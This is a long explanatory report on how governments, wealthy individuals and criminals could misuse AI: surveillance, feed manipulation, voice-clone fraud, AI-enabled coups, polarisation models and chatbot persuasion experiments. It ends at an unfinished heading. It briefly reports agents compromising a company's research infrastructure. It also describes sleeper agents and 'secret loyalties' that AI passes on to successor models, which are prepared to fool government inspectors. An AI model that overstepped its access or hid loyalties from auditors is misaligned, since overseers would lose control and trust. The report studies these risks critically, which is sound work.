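# How governments, wealthy individuals and malicious users could use AI before more advanced systems arrive

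## Who might use AI, for what, and in which period

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or finding a flaw in a program. The best-known systems today are general-purpose models, which companies train on very large amounts of text, images and computer code to handle many kinds of request. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps after a person has set the goal.

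People can harm one another with AI that works exactly as its users intend. A government can use it to watch its citizens, a wealthy individual can use it to slant what voters read, and a thief can use it to imitate a voice on the telephone. These uses are a more ordinary concern than what might happen if AI systems came to pursue goals of their own, a subject on which much has been written.

### The transition period

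The transition period is the years when strong AI tools are in wide use but people still choose the goals. It ends when AI systems outperform people at nearly all work. It has clearly begun, but people disagree about when it will end, partly because the definition combines how much AI can do with who decides what it does, and these need not change together.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's agents could by then carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the company's research department ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. They also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

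A November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October, agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that the agents remained weak at research judgement and that work which looked finished could contain serious mistakes. All these findings concern one employer, whose staff build the tools they use and whose work is largely code that a machine can test, so a hospital or a ministry may hand over much less work to agents.

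Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects this period to be short. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpted in January, he wrote that if progress continued at the same pace, AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. He thought it might be more capable than everyone within one or two years. He acknowledged that the pace might not hold.

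There may be no clear sign that this period has ended. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how daily life went on much as before after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Tests of AI ability also become less useful as models improve. METR, a research organisation, rates models by how long a person would need to do the tasks the models can complete, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

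For misuse, who sets the goals matters more than the level of skill. As long as a person picks the target, that person's motives and constraints largely determine the harm. However, the extent to which a person picks the target is a matter of degree. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

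### Three groups, and a pathway for each

Governments include ministries, police forces, armies and intelligence services, in both democracies and dictatorships. Wealthy individuals are people whose money or ownership lets them buy or steer AI systems on a scale few others can afford. A malicious user is a person or group, whether criminal, terrorist or state-backed, that uses AI to harm or deceive others. A pathway is the series of steps from a group's aim, through its use of AI, to an effect on society.

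A ministry that wants to know who organises protests could use software to link camera footage, phone locations and social media posts, which it already holds or can buy in bulk, to names. The software would work out who is in touch with whom and give officers a short list of people to question or arrest. Others would hear of the arrests and stay at home, and the opposition would shrink. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to change the analysis step, because many authoritarian regimes could already gather data on most citizens but found it too expensive to use efficiently. In a scene they invented as an illustration, police come for a man at his workplace after a prediction system flags him for posting angry messages and ordering smoke bombs and materials for a protest sign.

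The owner of a social media platform can act less visibly, because users cannot compare their feed with the one they would otherwise have had. Suppose the owner wants a bill to fail. Recommender software already decides which posts each user sees, and engineers could adjust it to show posts against the bill to more people. The bill could then fail because some users change their minds or because legislators fear that they will. Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment, published in 2014, in which Facebook altered the feeds of over half a million users and modestly changed the emotional content of what they posted afterwards. The experiment did not show an effect on votes, and Facebook was testing its product rather than pursuing an owner's political aim.

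A fraudster uses a voice-cloning program to copy a young woman's voice from a video she has posted, then phones her father in that voice with a story about an accident. The father pays. The fraudster can use the same program for the next thousand calls, and in time people stop trusting familiar voices on the phone, which harms even those who never lost any money.

A fraudster breaks the law almost everywhere, while a platform owner may break no law and a ministry can often have the law rewritten. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, drew a similar line between misuse by small actors, chiefly with biological and cyber weapons, and misuse by large actors that could end in totalitarian rule. Gizmodo quoted him as calling two of the dangers "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". Misuse for seizing power can consist entirely of legal steps. In an example from *Prioritization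 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, three large AI companies gain power by holding a critical mass of data, then sell the data to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

Lawful gains in power, such as a company's growth or a candidate's election win, are not harmful in themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who claims a concentration of power leads to catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction, such as courts, elections and a free press, would fail. One proposed reason for such a failure is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys one leader where human staff could refuse.

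These groups overlap, and one person can belong to two of them. A government may hire criminals, as US prosecutors alleged in 2017 when they charged two officers of Russia's security service with paying hackers to break into Yahoo accounts. A wealthy person may also hold office, as Silvio Berlusconi did when he was prime minister of Italy and controlled the country's largest commercial television company.

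### From malicious use to risk factors

In a 2018 report, Brundage and 25 co-authors, including Amodei (then at OpenAI), defined malicious use loosely as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This definition covers states that suppress dissent as well as criminals. They sorted the threats into digital security (hacking), physical security (for example, armed drones) and political security (surveillance, persuasion and deception).

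Their main argument was that AI lowers the cost of attacks by weakening the trade-off between scale and quality. Generic phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, are cheap to send but rarely work. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one victim, works better but takes skilled labour. Software that does the research and writing lets more people attack, lets them attack more often, and makes it profitable to target victims who were not worth the trouble before. Automation also gives attackers anonymity and distance from their victims, which may make them more willing to act.

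The paper was a forecast when it was published. It identified no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, and its evidence came largely from demonstrations by security researchers. It left out mass unemployment, races between competitors who mean no harm, and the wider question of corporate and state control of the technology, so it doesn't cover much of what a wealthy owner might lawfully do with AI.

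Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, took up some of what earlier work had set aside. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or a repressive regime that never falls. A risk factor makes such an outcome more likely without being one itself, and the standard example is war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claimed that AI can act as a risk factor if it already exists or developers have a clear path to building it. Their argument therefore does not require AI with general, human-level abilities.

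Even a weak AI tool can matter if it makes a dangerous event, such as a great power war, more likely. If AI raises the chance of such a war by *d* and changes nothing else, the chance of catastrophe rises by *d* × (the chance of catastrophe given war − the chance without war). With invented figures of 10 percentage points for *d*, 5% with war and 1% without, the increase is 0.4 percentage points.

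Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced two families of causes. The first is power relations:

- Between states, rivalry over AI can become an arms race. Governments then cut corners on safety and divert money and attention from other dangers, and they have more reason to build or use nuclear and biological weapons.
- Between states and corporations, technology companies can grow strong enough to bend regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
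- Between states and citizens, surveillance can make a repressive regime stable. Private firms supply much of the equipment. Amazon's Ring doorbell business had partnerships with more than 2,000 US police departments, and leaked emails showed its employees advising police on how to persuade reluctant residents to share footage.

The second family concerns information. Recommender systems that maximise the time people spend on a site favour content that makes them angry. Polarised voters elect representatives who will not compromise, and a misinformed public responds badly to a pandemic or to climate change. Deliberate campaigns exploit the same systems. In its 2016 operations, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, used features of Facebook's feed to gather like-minded people into large groups and then prime them for disinformation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin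 contracts, financed the company, so the case involves a government, a wealthy individual and malicious users.

This account is useful for identifying possible causes but uneven as evidence. The paper gives no probabilities, almost entirely leaves out the benefits of AI, and describes its own comparison of the paths as highly uncertain. That comparison ranks tension between states as most important because it affects five of the six sources of risk, while surveillance affects one. Some links are weaker than they look. The paper compares Alphabet's annual revenue with the GDP of countries to show corporate strength, but revenue includes the cost of everything a company buys from other businesses, and GDP does not. The claim that social media traps people in echo chambers was already disputed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

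People who worry about AI still disagree on whether the danger of misuse replaces the older concern, the danger of systems that escape control, or adds to it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the arguments of speakers on AI risk and found eight who said the danger was human misuse because AI has no will of its own. Seven feared that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control.

### Where wealthy individuals fall in the current scheme

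The most widely backed classification today comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of governments initiated after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Topics in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to cause harm intentionally | Crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
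| Malfunctions | The system fails to work as its developer or user intends | Unreliable output, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Wide deployment changes behaviour, organisations or society | Labour markets, human autonomy |

Fraudsters fit the top row exactly. Bengio and colleagues found that many tools for making harmful fake content are free or cheap, need no technical skill and allow anonymity, a finding quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They also found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations, something Brundage and colleagues could only predict.

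The platform owner does not fit well into any of the categories. Nothing has malfunctioned, and an intention to harm is hard to establish because the owner may sincerely believe that the favoured side is right. The effect does change society, but it comes from one person's decision, whereas the systemic category covers the consequences of millions of people and firms adopting AI. A ministry that watches its citizens under a valid statute raises some of the same difficulties.

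The scheme has also narrowed. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a section on market concentration, which noted that a few technology companies could gain a lot of power over how AI develops. The 2026 edition focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no section with that title, although India's technology minister lists concentration of power among the topics in his foreword. The narrower focus is defensible, but it tends to miss platform owners, who can re-rank a feed without a frontier model.

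Other classifications do include the concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the centralisation of power its own category, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes concentration in states from concentration in private companies. These classifications still treat the organisation as the unit, which obscures the role of a person who controls a company, funds a campaign and advises a president.

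### Frontier and open-weight models

The models a group can get affect what it can do and who will find out. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers. Most frontier models are closed: users reach them through an app or a paid connection, and the company can watch for abuse, close accounts and change the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can retrain open-weight models to remove their safeguards, that developers cannot monitor their use, and that nobody can recall the copies. Open weights also let poorer institutions adapt models to neglected languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year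 behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. For hacking, the size of that gap largely determines how long defenders have to prepare. Governments and billionaires can buy access to closed models, while criminals have good reason to prefer unmonitored open-weight models.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on all this is uneven. They consider it robust for AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but for risks that depend on future capabilities it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Different kinds of evidence also cover different steps of a pathway.

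Theoretical arguments describe the whole chain of events without testing any of it, while controlled experiments test a step in the middle. An uplift study, for instance, gives some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as the internet, then compares how well they do at the same task. The difference, called the uplift, does not measure how many people would seriously attempt the task or whether they would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory.

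Investigations of real attacks, police files and AI companies' reports of misuse they have detected prove that someone has used AI in a particular way, but they are poor guides to how often it happens. Companies see only their own customers, so they miss most misuse of open-weight models, and they choose which cases to publish. Collections of incidents need similar care. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses OECD records up to August 2026 to show harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. Its percentages are shares of all the harm labels in the records, so they don't measure how likely a given use of AI is to cause harm.

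Statistical and case studies can examine the last step, the effect on society, by comparing places or periods with more and less of some technology. Their usual weakness is that governments that buy surveillance systems differ in other ways from those that do not. Court and spending records matter most for wealthy individuals, whose conduct is often lawful and so does not appear in crime files. These records show who paid whom, but much less often what the money changed. Expert judgement can address any step, including steps that have not happened yet, though nobody can check judgements about those steps until they happen.

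## Arguments that AI lets a few people take or keep power

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes and most of the population to keep working. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike, which limits what a ruler dares to order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for willing helpers, so that a small group or even one person could take over a state, including an established democracy. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It focuses on heads of state, senior military officials and the leaders of the top AI companies, so its argument concerns governments and wealthy individuals far more than ordinary malicious users.

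More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought says this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Suppose, for illustration, that each person a plot needs has a 1% chance of refusing or informing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so is less than 1% with 500 people, about 60% with 50 and about 95% with five. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what their comrades do, so a plot can collapse all at once or win over a whole regiment. Still, if AI reduced the number of people a plot needs, it could make a coup easier well before it replaced every soldier and official.

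### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Singular loyalty, an AI workforce's obedience to one leader, can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army that fears a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey him. The supplier trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first if they conflict. In another scenario, an AI company trains the systems that replace its engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. Those systems will then carry out unethical orders that are legal.

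Forethought expects governments and the public to demand AI systems that respect the law, but "follow the law" is an incomplete instruction. In a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires, and a system may not know enough to recognise an illegal order. Present military AI leaves legal judgement to its human operators, and many officers would be reluctant to hand that judgement to a machine. But if no human operator remains and the machine makes no legal judgements, it will obey illegal orders too.

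A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its owner or the public. Forethought thinks the chief executive of a leading AI company is the most likely culprit. In this scenario, the executive replaces most of the research staff with AI systems that follow instructions, then orders those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor. Years later, the government buys a descendant of these models to run military equipment. Government inspectors test it carefully, but the company's own AI has prepared it to pass.

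A few people could gain power through exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion or political strategy, even if the army never buys robots. Forethought expects access to narrow because fewer companies will be able to pay for the largest models, and a government may merge them for security reasons. It also expects managers inside each company to restrict dangerous models to fewer employees, while the chief executive or a minister can demand an exemption. In one scenario, a company that has automated its factories switches them to making small drones when the government tries to break it up. In another, a president uses superior hacking tools to take control of the army's machines. Neither the company nor the president would need to defeat the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other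 forces from stepping in.

The three mechanisms strengthen one another. An executive whose AI staff obey openly can order them to build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and outsiders with weaker models will struggle to detect those loyalties.

### How much of the argument holds now

Forethought said in April 2025 that all three mechanisms depend on AI much more advanced than the systems available then. Singular and secret loyalty also require governments and armies to hand over large parts of their work to AI. The full argument therefore applies only at the very end of the transition period or after it.

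Some premises of these arguments already hold. Rulers still depend on other people's cooperation, and a small number of companies build the leading models. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions. These companies also use new models internally for months before the public can. Governments leave many legal powers unused because they lack staff, so cheap AI labour could help a leader enforce neglected laws against opponents without changing the law.

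The evidence for secret loyalty is weaker. Researchers have built sleeper agents, models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that planting it in a prominent model would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. The risk of being noticed has since fallen somewhat, as OpenAI's 2026 figures on its research agents show, but a company still needs employees to build its next model, and they might talk. It is unclear whether detection will keep up. Auditors will have better tools too, but they may have weaker models than the company they are inspecting and less access to its training data.

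The report's scenarios are illustrations, and the historical record of coups concerns human armies, so they establish only a conditional claim. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, and one person could decide whom the machines obey, an old check on power would disappear. The reasoning is sound. It is more doubtful that one group would get a large and lasting lead in AI and that nobody with the power to stop it would notice in time.

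### Why a ruler might want a divided public

A democratic leader also needs votes, which robots cannot cast, but AI may make it cheaper to change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) works out which distribution of opinion a ruler would choose in that case. A ruler without rivals would choose something close to an even split.

In the model, a ruling group (the "elite") faces a choice between two policies, 0 and 1, in every period. Circumstances change at random and determine which policy the elite wants. A policy needs majority support to take effect, and at an exact tie the elite decides. Before the decision, the elite can pay to shift opinion. Small shifts are cheap, and the cost rises faster than the size of the shift. The elite then solves this problem in each period:

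*V*ₛ(*p*) = the maximum over *p′* of { *u*(*p′*, *s*) − *c*(*p′* − *p*) + *β* [ *π V*₁(*p′*) + (1 − *π*) *V*₀(*p′*) ] }

Here *p* is the share of the public that supports policy 1 at the start, and *p′* is the share after the elite's persuasion. Current circumstances, *s*, favour either policy 1 or policy 0. The elite's gain, *u*, is a fixed prize *H* if the majority allows the policy the elite wants and zero if not, and *c* is the cost of persuasion. The remaining terms give the value of the elite's starting position in the next period. In these terms, *π* is the probability that circumstances will then favour policy 1, *β* measures how much the elite cares about the future, and *V* is the total value of a starting position.

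Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs $1,000 × *x*², and that getting a policy is worth $400,000 to a ruler. If a 51:49 majority opposes the policy, the ruler has to move opinion one point to reach a tie, which costs $1,000. If the majority is 90:10, the ruler has to move opinion 40 points, which costs $1.6 million. That is four times what the policy is worth, so the ruler doesn't try. Moving opinion more than 20 points always costs more than the policy is worth.

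At the same prices, a ruler can save money by weakening a majority that already agrees with them. Suppose that 65% of the public supports the policy the ruler wants this year, and that there is an even chance the ruler will want the opposite next year, which is the last year in the model and counts as much as this one. If the ruler does nothing now, there is a 50% chance of having to move opinion 15 points next year for $225,000, so the expected cost is $112,500. If the ruler instead spends $25,000 now to bring the majority down to 60%, next year's possible cost falls to $100,000. The expected cost next year is then $50,000, which makes the total $75,000 and saves the ruler $37,500. Kunievsky proves more generally that a single elite may leave opinion alone, but whenever it moves opinion, it moves it towards an even split.

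In Kunievsky's second model, two elites with opposite wishes take turns in power. If the public favors the current ruler's policy 60:40, next year's ruler will pay $100,000 to flip the majority and win a prize of $400,000. At 70:30, flipping the majority would cost the whole $400,000, so the rival leaves it alone. A ruler who starts at 65:35 therefore does best by spending $25,000 to raise support to 70:30, which buys an even chance, worth $200,000, of getting the desired policy next year. Without a rival, the same ruler would have pushed support down. Kunievsky calls positions that are safe from the rival "semi-lock" regions.

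Cheaper persuasion makes these positions harder to hold. With the prize still at $400,000:

| Cost of moving opinion by *x* points | From 51:49 to a tie | From 90:10 to a tie | Widest gap worth closing | Smallest majority a rival leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 × *x*² | $1,000 | $1,600,000 | 20 points | 70:30 |
| $500 × *x*² | $500 | $800,000 | 28 points | 78:22 |
| $100 × *x*² | $100 | $160,000 | 63 points | None |

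In the bottom row, moving even a unanimous public to a tie costs only $250,000. Kunievsky's computer solutions for a long contest between two elites show a similar pattern. Opinion often stays where it is when persuasion is expensive, even if that is near consensus, but when persuasion is cheap, neither side can keep a lasting lead and opinion drifts to an even split.

The model represents AI only as a lower cost of persuasion, and experiments would have to test whether AI really lowers that cost. The model also leaves out much that would hinder a ruler. Its citizens never change their minds on their own, the party out of power cannot campaign, and no newspaper reports that someone is manipulating the public. "Polarisation" here means only that the public is evenly divided, which need not involve hostility.

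The result also depends on rulers not knowing what they will want later. A ruler who is sure of always wanting the same policy has no reason to weaken support for it, and most rulers are fairly sure they want to stay in office. The model may therefore explain why a government would keep people divided over tariffs or a foreign alliance, but it does little to explain why a government would want them divided over whether it should stay in power.

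### Amodei's four tools of repression

An autocrat has less need of a majority and can combine persuasion with force. The main text on this is the 20,000-word essay that Amodei published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He shares the premise that humans limit repression because there are things they will not do. He is concerned about a state controlling what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a very large number of AI systems more capable than human experts.

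He fears four tools. The first is a swarm of millions of fully autonomous armed drones, which could defeat foreign armies and also follow individual citizens. The second is surveillance that reads and interprets the world's electronic messages, so that officials could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. The third is propaganda from personal AI agents that get to know people over years and gradually shape their opinions. The last is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" that would tell a leader how to combine the other three.

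Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and an existing system of AI surveillance. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries that host large data centres third, and AI companies, by implication including his own, fourth. He notes that an AI company could use its products to brainwash its many users, although it lacks a state's legitimacy and much of what it would have to do is illegal.

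The four tools are at very different stages. Drones already dominate parts of the war in Ukraine, but Amodei acknowledges that they were not yet fully autonomous when he wrote. His argument about propaganda starts from reports of people who form intense attachments to chatbots or lose touch with reality while using them. He then claims that much stronger models could brainwash "many (most?)" people, but harm to some vulnerable users is weak evidence for that. Even a persuasive agent would have to compete with friends, rival agents and people's own experience.

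Surveillance needs the least new technology. Amodei points out that the US government could probably record conversations in public places on a massive scale without violating the constitution. AI could then transcribe the recordings and work out citizens' attitudes from them. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that US agencies can already buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. A legislature could close these gaps in the law.

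Amodei replies to two objections. The first is that nuclear weapons would deter a country from conquering others with AI. He doubts this because AI might help to find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and because a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment to respond. The second is that defences will improve along with attacks. He thinks this will be true only for countries whose AI is about as good as the attacker's. Even with a balance of power, he adds, several equally strong states could deter one another while each represses its own people, who have no comparable AI.

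His remedies include denying China advanced chips, arming democracies with AI, and banning them from using it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange to justify new American weapons by the danger of Chinese repression, since he concedes that the Chinese people are its most likely victims. The objection has some force, but his essay also describes the separate danger of one country conquering others. A more serious problem is that China's leaders can apply the same argument to the United States, which would feed the arms race that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe. Critics have also questioned his motives. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others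 point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. These interests do not make his claims false, but they are a reason to check them against other evidence.

### Power that concentrates without a coup

Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, also thinks that people who focus on sudden takeovers can miss slower changes. *Extreme power concentration*, her profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how seizures of power could combine with economic change and a decline in people's ability to understand what is happening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagined a United States that still holds elections. Political parties use AI systems from big technology companies to pick their candidates, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the best handouts. Meanwhile, a small group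 of very rich people decides on foreign policy and investment, and none of this requires anyone to break the law.

The economic argument is that AI could make governments and employers less dependent on people's labour. Workers can withhold their labour, so governments and employers have to take some account of what they want. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI could do such work, a billionaire could buy computing power instead of hiring people, and wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the project was a good idea. Governments would also have less reason to please their citizens if most tax revenue came from a few AI companies. Forethought compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that rely on oil or mineral income to become less accountable. But Norway was a stable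 democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work may survive a change in where government revenue comes from.

The other part is about information. Companies and officials may keep their AI work secret. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best models to follow. People may also rely on AI advisers that favour the company that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody checked. In the profile's invented scenario, a firm called Apex supplies the advisory systems to a government council that oversees AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking Apex's merger would ruin the economy, and the president's proposal to block it is quietly dropped.

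This argument is the one most relevant to wealthy individuals, but its full version requires AI that can do most human work. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, of a kind already seen in history. Economic power is also fairly dispersed to begin with. According to 80,000 Hours, as of September 2025 no country earned more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earned as much as 1%.

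The profile lists several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may prove to have limited ability at persuasion or research, competition may give ordinary customers very capable models, and people may distrust AI too much to rely on it for a takeover. Voters, courts, the media and rival companies all stand to lose from concentrated power and would resist it. Hadshar responds that they can resist only what they can see. This worry is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test, because if no concentration is visible, there may be none or someone may be hiding it. Her two publications shouldn't count as independent support for each other, since they share an author and many of the same mechanisms.

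### The narrow corridor

A state can also become too weak to protect anyone's freedom. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the state and society are about equally strong. On one side is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that crushes society, and on the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state that cannot keep order or protect rights. (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The paper uses the term for systems that match at least the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks.

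In the despotic route, AI makes laws easier to enforce. Many laws are tolerable only because officials cannot enforce them fully. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which in 2022 had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned to do this from human drivers, whom the police rarely stop for it. Once cameras and AI can record every such offence, officials can punish all of them, or only those of people they dislike. Even when the aim is only efficiency, automation also moves decisions from the many officials who deal with the public to whoever runs the central system, which again produces singular loyalty.

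The state could also become too weak to govern if individuals and private groups get capable AI faster than it does. Bullock and colleagues expect some of them to use AI to hide money, invent identities and generate more activity than regulators can follow. If citizens stop believing that the state can govern, they may stop cooperating with it. This is the only argument in the group in which malicious users play a leading part, and open-weight models make it more plausible.

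Bullock and colleagues describe how industrialisation made it easier for workers to organise and harder for rulers to suppress them. Democratic states responded with social insurance and formal rules for collective bargaining, which weakened revolutionary movements. Institutions can therefore adapt, but in this case they took generations. The dispute about AI is largely about whether they will have that long.

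Governments also adopt new tools slowly and badly, which both frustrates and protects citizens. In one trial that Bullock and colleagues cite, software correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results. A would-be despot would face similar delays and inconsistency. The corridor theory's weakness is that it fits any outcome. Nobody has measured how wide the corridor is, and the theory gives no way to tell which side a given country is likelier to leave it by.

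### Rivals with the same tools and safeguards that centralise control

Most of these writers hope that rivals can help limit any one group's power. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that hidden loyalties in one company's AI could not affect every system and the systems could monitor one another. This fails if all the suppliers use the same company's AI to design their products. Foreign rivals alone also do little to protect a state's citizens, as Amodei's point about several repressive powers shows. Sharing the best models widely would help prevent coups but would also help terrorists and criminals. Forethought therefore suggests different rules for different abilities: broad access to AI that is good at strategy, access for defenders first for hacking, and supervision by several public bodies for weapons.

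Some measures meant to make AI safer could also help a few people seize power. One proposal is to merge all leading AI research into a single national project, which could reduce reckless competition and protect the models from theft. Forethought warns that the project's systems could not be checked for hidden loyalties by a comparable rival, and that whoever ran the project would have exclusive access to them by design. 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight of AI companies, a milder measure, might stop a chief executive from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

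Amodei proposes that the US government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He would limit this power to four risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and add safeguards against political favouritism. A president could still try to use the power to punish an uncooperative company. How well the system prevented this would depend on who ran the tests and whether a court could quickly overrule the decision.

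A leader determined to take power could also remove the safeguards. Forethought concedes this but gives two reasons to build them anyway. First, some are hard for one side to remove, such as conditions in a contract between an AI company and a government. The later dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this claim. Second, many people who would seize power if it were easy will never try if it is hard. Neither reason applies to a determined ruler in a crisis. The remaining protection in that case is that other people still have to carry out the order. Amodei would build that protection into the weapons by giving a court or a legal review panel control of an off switch, and would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country.

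## Experiments on changing political opinions

Kunievsky's model assumes that AI makes persuasion cheaper. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption in experiments that randomly assign some people to talk to a persuasive chatbot and others not to. If the two groups start out alike and end up with different opinions, the conversation very probably caused the difference. The results matter for governments, wealthy individuals and malicious users because any of them could run such a chatbot. But the experiments test only whether the chatbot changes people's minds, not whether it would reach enough people to change a vote or a law.

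### Talking politics with a chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Several of the researchers worked at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models, which the researchers had told which side to argue for. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. They then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

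Across all the versions the researchers tried, the average opinion rating moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, for example from 50 to 59.4. This does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

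Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied opinions of candidates in real elections, which are usually firmer. In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens talked to a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved just over two points towards him (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*). The larger shift was roughly four times the effect of political adverts in 2016 and 2020 (AEI, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points before the 2025 elections. The US shifts were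 probably smaller because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the US, 3.1 percentage points more participants chose Harris after talking to the pro-Harris bot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent gap was 8.4 points for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and 9.8 for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. Each US bot also made its candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote.

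It is less certain how long these effects last. Lin and colleagues tracked individual American participants and found that about a third of their change in opinion remained more than a month later. By then, the difference in candidate preference between people who had talked to the pro-Harris bot and those who had talked to the pro-Trump bot was about a quarter of its original size, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it's unclear whether the same conversations would work in an ordinary campaign.

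### Many facts, some of them false

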